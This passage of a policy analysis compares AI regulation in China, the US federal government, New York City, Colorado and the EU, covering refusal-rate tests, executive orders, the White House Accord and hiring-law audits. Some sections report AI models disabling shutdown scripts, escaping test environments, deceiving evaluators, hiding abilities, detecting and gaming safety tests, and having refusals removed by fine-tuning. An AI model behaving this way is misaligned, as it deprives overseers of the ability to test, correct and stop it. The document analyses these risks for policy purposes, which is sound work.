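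The standard also requires "technical measures" to help a model respond to the intent of users' input. This requirement is the closest the standard comes to addressing alignment, but it has no pass rate.

### Filing before launch

Under Article 17 of the Measures, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Measures don't define that phrase. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a lighter registration with the local internet regulator.

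The company usually runs the tests itself. According to Bit Wise, a company may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said almost no company had. The company submits its test questions, its blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report.

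The authorities then test the model themselves before it launches, and they have discretion over the score it needs to pass. Bit Wise also cites NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. NetEase found that provincial regulators often wanted higher scores than the standard requires, and recommended at least 5,000 questions and a refusal rate of 97%. The second version of the chatbot above, which refused 95.3% of the questions it should refuse, meets the published limit but might not satisfy such a regulator.

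By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to a notice from the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Of the filings, 133 were new in September and October. The notice includes only successful filings and registrations, so it can't be used to calculate a refusal rate or to tell how many providers gave up or had to retest.

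Penalties for violating the Measures come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Enforcement depends partly on companies being honest in their paperwork, and Bit Wise reports an anonymous Beijing tech worker's claim that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

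### Loss of control: in the frameworks but not in the tests

The 2024 document warned providers about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It included no test for these behaviors, and the 2025 standard omits the warning. Chinese policy on loss of control developed in a separate, non-binding document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the new version called for a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority", and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the internet regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human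 control. China Daily (2025) quotes him as calling this change a "major leap".

The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes misalignment much more directly. It lists insufficient "safety alignment" during training as one reason a model may fail to absorb safety rules. A separate entry covers behavior that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and others that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores.

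This entry is closer to what researchers mean by alignment than anything in the articles of the EU AI Act, though it doesn't specify whose expectations count. The 2025 standard doesn't test for any of these behaviors, so a model that sabotaged its own shutdown could get a perfect score on the question bank.

The framework may influence regulation indirectly. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with NIST's framework. China's rules on labeling AI-generated content have already gone from guidance to binding standards. Legislation may also follow. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that in July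 2026 the internet regulator consulted the public on a revision of its general rules for online services, with a new section on AI that includes responses to larger safety risks.

### How much a pass rate proves

The case for the Chinese approach is partly practical, since a developer knows what score it needs and an official can repeat the test. Sheehan and Singer find that China's AI policy community regards standards and model evaluations as light-touch tools that experts can revise quickly, without burdensome new regulation. The Measures call for "tolerant and cautious" management, and Wen argues that safety rules don't stifle innovation if their strictness matches the level of risk. Some companies also prefer limits on output to limits on training data. In 2024, Alibaba asked for more freedom over what its models learn from and accepted tighter restrictions on what they produce.

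The pass rate depends on someone's judgment of whether each answer is free of the 31 risks, and the standard has the provider write the criteria for recognizing them. If 40 of 1,000 answers are borderline cases of "harming the national image", a lenient grader might report 92% and a strict one 88%. The standard fixes the threshold but leaves these judgments to the company, subject to the regulator's own tests.

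Prepared questions are also a narrow sample of what people ask. Bit Wise points out that the tests don't require red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. A model might refuse a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but answer when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The standard also doesn't require providers to keep the test questions out of the training data, so a model can score well because it was trained on them.

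A pass rate also means less if the model can recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the level of American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

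Better testing would not fix the problem with the political content. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The required keywords and the questions to refuse need to cover only the first two categories, political content and discrimination. A truthful account of the Tiananmen crackdown could count as a failure, so a model can improve its score by becoming less honest. The US government also sets a political condition, "ideological neutrality", but only for models that federal agencies buy.

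A regulator could use the same method with a different list. For example, it could require a model to stop when told to in at least 9,999 of 10,000 trials, including trials in which stopping leaves a task unfinished. That would set a numerical threshold for "reliably" in the EU's description of loss of control.

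## US executive orders: from dual-use models to ideological neutrality

The United States has no national law comparable to the EU AI Act or China's Interim Measures, so presidents have set much of federal AI policy through executive orders. President Biden's main order dealt with models that could help people build weapons or could evade human control. President Trump revoked it, set a political standard for the chatbots that federal agencies buy, and later renamed the technology.

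### The dual-use foundation model

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its full text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages. Its central safety definition was that of a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. A model had to meet all of these conditions:

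- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels).
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

A report on models that anyone can download, by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reproduces the order's three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets. The third is permitting the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".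 The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangerous tasks could also count.

The definition depended mostly on what a model could do, but the order never specified what counted as a high level of performance. The definition also required a minimum number of parameters, which excluded small models, however dangerous.

The deception clause does not specify who does the deceiving. It could cover a model that hides its actions from its operator, or one that helps a person fool a safety inspector. Either way, the clause concerns capability, so a model that could deceive its operators but never did would meet the condition. A model that openly ignored a shutdown command might not, because it would be evading control without deceiving anyone. The EU's Code of Practice covers this case better because it addresses whether humans can reliably shut a model down.

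### "Easily modified" and the rule on safeguards

The order also covered models that were not yet dangerous but that someone could easily make so. It didn't specify whether "easily" referred to money, time, skill or access to data.

Suppose a company trains an invented 70-billion-parameter model, Cedar, on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone who downloads Cedar and trains it on another 10 million tokens to stop it from refusing dangerous requests uses about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, or one part in 1.5 million of the original training, which is easy by any standard. Teaching Cedar a weapons skill it never had might take just as little computing power but require laboratory data that few people have. A court or agency would have had to decide whether that was also easy. Some later bills in Congress reuse the phrase.

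A model met the definition even if its developer gave it to users with technical safeguards against the unsafe capabilities. If Cedar could explain how to make a nerve agent but refused every such request, it was still a dual-use model. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, a provider can keep an assistant out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses.

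The American rule makes sense because users can bypass a model's safeguards with deceptive prompts, and thieves who steal its parameters can remove the safeguards. Good safeguards did not exempt a careful developer's model from the definition, but this drawback is limited because meeting the definition did not make a model illegal. The order used the definition mainly to decide which companies had to give the government information.

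### The reporting threshold

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests. The order set no pass mark for these tests.

Companies also didn't have to decide whether their models met the definition, because until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds and the definition covered different models. Cedar, trained with about one sixteenth of the operations in the general threshold, could meet every part of the definition without its developer having to report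 anything. A specialized DNA model with five billion parameters was too small and narrow to meet the definition but could exceed the biological threshold.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### From "safety-impacting" to "high-impact" AI

Order 14110 also led to rules for the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defined "safety-impacting AI" in memo M-24-10. This meant AI whose output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. A second category, "rights-impacting AI", covered decisions about matters such as civil rights and access to public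 services.

These categories depended on how an agency used a system, not on how capable the system was. A simple statistical program was safety-impacting if a veterans' hospital used it to decide which patients to treat first, while an advanced chatbot used only to draft the hospital's newsletters was not. Agencies had to test systems in both categories, assess their impact and monitor them. From December 1, 2024, they had to stop using any system that didn't comply, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

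Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and told OMB to revise its memos. The new order did not define safety, but it called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", an aim that Trump later turned into a purchasing rule.

OMB's replacement memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo dropped "safety" from the category's name and removed the climate and environment from the definition, but it kept much of the rest of the definition and most of the duties set under the previous president. The hospital's program still needed testing before use, an impact assessment,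 monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Unlike the earlier orders, it describes how a model should behave. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological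 judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order's opening section gives examples of the behavior Trump objected to, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders when asked for pictures of them. This was a real error, and a rule on historical accuracy could reasonably cover it.

A company can still sell any model it likes to private customers. But maintaining a separate version for the government costs money, so the company may prefer to adjust the model it sells to everyone.

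In December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, OMB issued memo M-26-04, which explains how vendors should show compliance, mainly through documents. At a minimum, an agency asks the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the product), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs more can ask about training, system prompts, bias evaluations and the controls available to customers. The order requires OMB to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable.

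Contracts must require compliance. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable period and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. OMB didn't set a minimum score for models, so a vendor can't know in advance how many biased answers would amount to a violation.

The exception for visible judgments also weakens the neutrality principle. Suppose a vendor instructs its model to favor lower taxes when discussing economic policy. The vendor breaks the rule if it hides the instruction but may comply if it publishes it where users can readily find it, even though the model's answers are the same. The ban on encoding judgments also covers only intentional conduct, while much political bias in language models comes unintentionally from training data.

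### What a test of neutrality could measure

Critics of the order object that neutrality has no agreed baseline, but a tester can still measure whether a model treats two sides equally. Suppose an agency asks a chatbot for 100 short essays in favor of stricter gun laws and 100 in favor of looser ones, and the chatbot refuses 5 of the first group and 12 of the second. The gap of seven percentage points could be due to chance, because the margin of error with samples this small is about eight points. With 1,000 requests on each side, the margin would fall to about two and a half points, and the same gap would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

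Equal treatment is only one meaning of neutrality, and it can conflict with truthfulness. If one party claims that a vaccine causes an illness and the evidence shows that it doesn't, a truthful answer favors the other party. A model that gave both claims equal space would treat the parties equally but mislead the reader. Anyone testing a model for neutrality also has to choose which disputes to include and whose opinion counts as the center, since an answer on health care that seems moderate in Canada might seem left-wing in Texas.

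The order makes this harder by naming only one dogma, DEI. Its opening section lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with it. Researchers have studied and disputed both concepts for decades, and a vendor can't tell from the order whether an accurate summary of that research would count as truth-seeking or as ideology.

### New names for the institute and for AI

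The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". The center still had to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which overlap heavily with the dangerous tasks in Order 14110.

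A year later Trump returned to those risks in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight, and some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. TechTarget pointed out that the White House had not yet defined which models qualified, and that participation might be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts.

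The executive order of September 29, 2026 renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and defined the new term as everything covered by "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the definition that Order 14179 also uses. The term therefore includes spam filters as well as the most advanced models. It applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley sees the order as a signal that federal legislation may change too.

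Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model that had reached, or was close to, real superintelligence. If he is right, agency reports could use "SI" for any AI system, while statutes use it only for the most powerful ones.

### The White House Accord

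On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's elements as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

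The signatories "believe each company should implement" these measures. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only in a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The one-page Accord thus lets the companies that signed it decide what safety requires. Martin finds it less detailed than the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

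The Accord contained no dates. In Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the White House's statement of December 3 supplies them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
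| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are easier to check than the Accord itself, since a company either has an auditor on January 1 or doesn't. But they remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the January 1 deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

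The statement also uses the word "alignment", which is rare in federal policy. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't access technical systems "in unexpected ways". This ties alignment to one kind of behavior an auditor could look for in a model's logs. But "unexpected" is a weaker test than "uninstructed", the word NIST and two security agencies had used in October to define a control incident. A developer that has seen its agent break into other computers may expect it to do so again, even though nobody told it to.

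Opinions of the Accord differ mainly on whether self-regulation can work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, while the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Martin's objection about incentives is the most persuasive, because safety work takes money and computing power away from improving products, and the Accord adds no penalty for neglecting it.

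Prosecutors may give the Accord some indirect force. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the Accord's call for rigorous internal controls but creates no new legal obligations. Under the guidance, companies should be able to explain what their AI has authority to do and how managers learn of incidents. Unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, and a good compliance program can earn credit even if it failed to prevent a crime. Instructing a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a compliance program works. A company that ignored its own Accord commitments would have a harder time convincing a prosecutor that its program was serious.

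### Compliance when definitions change with the president

Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. OMB replaced memo M-24-10 four months after the deadline for agencies to meet its requirements. Cedar's developer might have spent 2024 preparing to report weapons-related tests to the Commerce Department, in case the department lowered its threshold. In 2025 it would have had no such duty. In 2026 it could volunteer for a review whose scope the government had not yet defined.

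One advantage of short-lived definitions is that an administration can correct a bad threshold without waiting for Congress. The move from "safety-impacting" to "high-impact" AI also shows that a new administration doesn't always discard its predecessor's work. But companies plan models and federal contracts over several years, so they have more reason to invest in tests that multiple texts call for under different names than in compliance with a rule that the next president may revoke. The EU's Code of Practice, Biden's order and NIST's renamed center all cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a developer can reuse much of its evidence.

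Some wording from executive orders also survives in more durable texts. California's SB 53 uses the 10^26 threshold, although the federal order that introduced the figure is no longer in force.

Evidence that a model is ideologically neutral is harder to reuse, because it depends on what the current administration considers ideological. A future president could keep both 2025 principles but replace "DEI" with another example of dogma. A vendor that had adjusted its model to satisfy the first version might then have to retrain it, even though the facts the model was supposed to report truthfully had not changed.

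## New York City's hiring law and Colorado's AI Act: vague terms and compliance

Two early American laws on automated decisions have had little effect so far. Few employers have published the audits that New York City's hiring law requires, and Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. Both laws were written to prevent discrimination, not catastrophes, but they rely on vague words such as "substantially" and "reasonable", which also appear in laws on more dangerous systems.

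### "Substantially assist or replace"

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or makes recommendations about job applicants or employees, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

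The city council didn't define "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did so in a rule that it completed in April 2023, after two drafts. An employer is covered if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision

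The first draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" a conclusion, but the department dropped that word. A recruiter who moves an applicant from sixth to fourth place on a list because of a score has modified a conclusion but probably hasn't overruled it. Even the first draft seemed to "define and limit" the law's scope, according to Ray and Paretti's *New York City Proposes Rules* (2022).

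The final rule is fairly precise, but an employer can avoid it without changing the software. Suppose an employer uses the CV-screening tool from the EU example to help choose whom to interview. It gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the application 35% and a written test 25%. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 35% and raises the recruiter's to 40%, the law no longer applies, although the shortlist may be almost the same. The law still applies to an employer that rejects people on the score alone, because it covers screening at any stage.

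The employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to document or report it, unlike a provider that claims an exemption under the EU AI Act.

### The study of 391 employers

In late 2023, a few months after the city began enforcing the law, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results, which include two audits that employers supplied when the researchers contacted them.

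| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use a hiring tool at all, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be using a covered tool illegally, or have posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether the missing audit is a violation. The 18 audits would mean that 45% of employers using covered tools had published one if 40 of the 391 employers used such tools, but only 6% if 300 did.

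Whether the law applied depended heavily on employers' own judgment. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about other kinds of work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

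The published audits may also give too favorable a picture, because employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 38/50 = 0.76. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could keep using this tool under that law, but publishing the ratio could help someone sue under another one.

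Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Employers had a reason to hide bad results, since a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines, but this doesn't prove that they did.

An audit can also hide bias by combining different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's example calculation for appearing to merge data across positions and employers. Suppose a tool advances 60% of men and 40% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each type of job, the ratio of their overall selection rates is 1.0, although the ratio within each type is only 0.67.

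*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also suggests limited use of the law. It found 44 reports by November 2024, covering 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. A count of audits also misses some of the law's effects. Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

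Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on a system's purpose, so that the law covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. This would probably help more than another definition of "substantially", because the rule on weights is already clear but only the employer knows the weights.

### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same set.

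The gap is better evidence of poor checking by the city than of vague wording in the law. The auditors found that staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department also relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The comparison covers only employers that had published an audit, so it can't show how many others wrongly decided they were exempt.

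The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those steps could help it learn how an employer uses a score, which it can't learn from a website.

### The terms in Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered far more than the hiring decisions addressed by the city's law. It imposed duties on both the developers of AI systems and the companies that use them, called deployers. The definitions of its main terms relied on one another.

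| Term | Meaning in the act | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential decision | A decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on access to, or the terms of, services and opportunities such as jobs, housing, loans and health care | Which effects are significant enough |
| High-risk system | AI that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it | How likely the output must be to change the result |
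| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors a protected group | How large a difference in outcomes is unlawful |
| Reasonable care | The care a company must take against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | Which precautions are enough |

The act therefore classified a system as "high-risk" based on its use, not its capabilities. The CV tool with a 35% weight would probably have qualified, because its score could change who got an interview. A company could violate the act without intending to discriminate if it failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable bias.

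Colorado's act gave companies some help with the term "reasonable care." A company that carried out the act's specific duties, such as a deployer's risk-management program and annual impact assessments, was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut the presumption. Violations carried a civil penalty of $20,000 each, and only the attorney general could enforce the act, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

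### Postponement, lawsuit and repeal

Polis signed the act with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the date to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, which according to LawFuel was the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act.

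The main objections were of different kinds:

| Objection | Who raised it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Terms such as "high-risk", "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care" lack adequate definitions | xAI | Clarity of definitions |
| The act made companies prevent unintended disparities but exempted some efforts to increase diversity | Justice Department; xAI also attacked the exemption | Equal protection, and the politics of diversity policy |
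| xAI's chatbot Grok would have to promote the state's views | xAI | Free speech |
| The act regulated business outside Colorado | xAI | Interstate commerce |
| The act covered too much and burdened businesses | Industry critics | Cost |

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains xAI's argument that the law's vague wording denied companies fair notice of their duties and gave the attorney general almost unlimited discretion. The Justice Department objected to what "algorithmic discrimination" included, so a clearer definition with the same content wouldn't have satisfied it.

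No court ruled on whether the act's terms were too vague, and the repeal doesn't prove that they were. Byte Back (2026) lists the act's scope, its cost and uncertainty about compliance among the early criticisms. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, also seen in President Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's postponement of its own rules. As ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes, legislators dropped the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. That they did so rather than defining them better suggests that cost mattered at least as much as clarity.

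### What replaced it

The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a vague term. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool and, after an unfavorable decision, explain its role. The person can then ask for a human review and correct inaccurate data.

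The same hiring process can fall under one law and outside another. Suppose again that the CV tool's score counts for 35% and a recruiter's own reading of the CV counts for 40%. The recruiter understands the score, considers the other evidence and can change the result.

| Law | Does it cover this use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Another criterion has more weight, and the score doesn't overrule anyone |
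| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | No | A human is genuinely involved |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Probably | A 35% weight is more than trivial and can change the outcome |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | The tool's intended purpose is on the high-risk list |

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado's law covers even tools that only "guide" or "assist" a decision. What counts as more than trivial influence depends partly on the attorney general's rules. His office proposed both a "low" and a "high" threshold in August, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

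A revised draft followed in October, with a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise leaves those words undefined and does not bind the attorney general in future cases. He asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. The xAI lawsuit was still under way that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

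The new law also gives legal weight to the developer's intentions. Developers must tell customers what their tools are for. 葉 reports that in a state discrimination case, a developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. A developer could therefore limit its liability by describing a narrow use, much as a provider can under the EU's high-risk rules.

### Could courts have defined "reasonable care"?

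Defenders of open-ended legal standards can point to their long use. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers all owe reasonable care, and no legislature could list every precaution in advance, so courts supply the details case by case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, so the decision also showed other owners that following industry custom might not be enough to avoid liability.

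The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a bias test for the CV tool costs $20,000, and without it there is a 10% chance that unfair rejections will cost applicants $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000, so a careful company would pay for the test. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $10,000, and the company could reasonably skip the test. This calculation requires an estimate of the probability, and past cases help companies judge which estimates a court will accept.

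Colorado's standard never produced any cases because the act never took effect. Cases would probably have been rare anyway, because only the attorney general, not the people harmed, could have enforced the act, and companies often settle with regulators before a court explains what the law requires. In New York City, Wright and colleagues also found no case law in 2024 to guide employers on how to present their disclosures. Rejected applicants seldom know how much weight an employer gave to a score, and the small fines give employers little reason to fight a case to judgment.

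Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The appeals court ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* four years after the barges sank, and a company might replace its hiring model several times in that period. The delay is less of a problem in discrimination law, where judges could have borrowed from decades of cases about employment tests, than for harms with few precedents. One example is catastrophic harm, which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent.

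Colorado's new law is unlikely to produce many rulings soon either. Individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. For the next few years, companies will therefore have to learn what "materially influences" means mainly from the attorney general's rules.

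## Consumer and product liability law: the safety people may expect

Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care before any court could apply it, but courts have long applied similar standards to defective products and misleading advertisements. Product liability and consumer protection laws now apply to AI, though they don't define AI safety. Under product liability law, a product's safety depends on what people may expect of it, or on how its risks compare with its benefits. Under consumer protection law, much depends on what the seller has claimed.

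### "Entitled to expect" in the EU

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 of that year to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

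The new EU Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems and software that runs online among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

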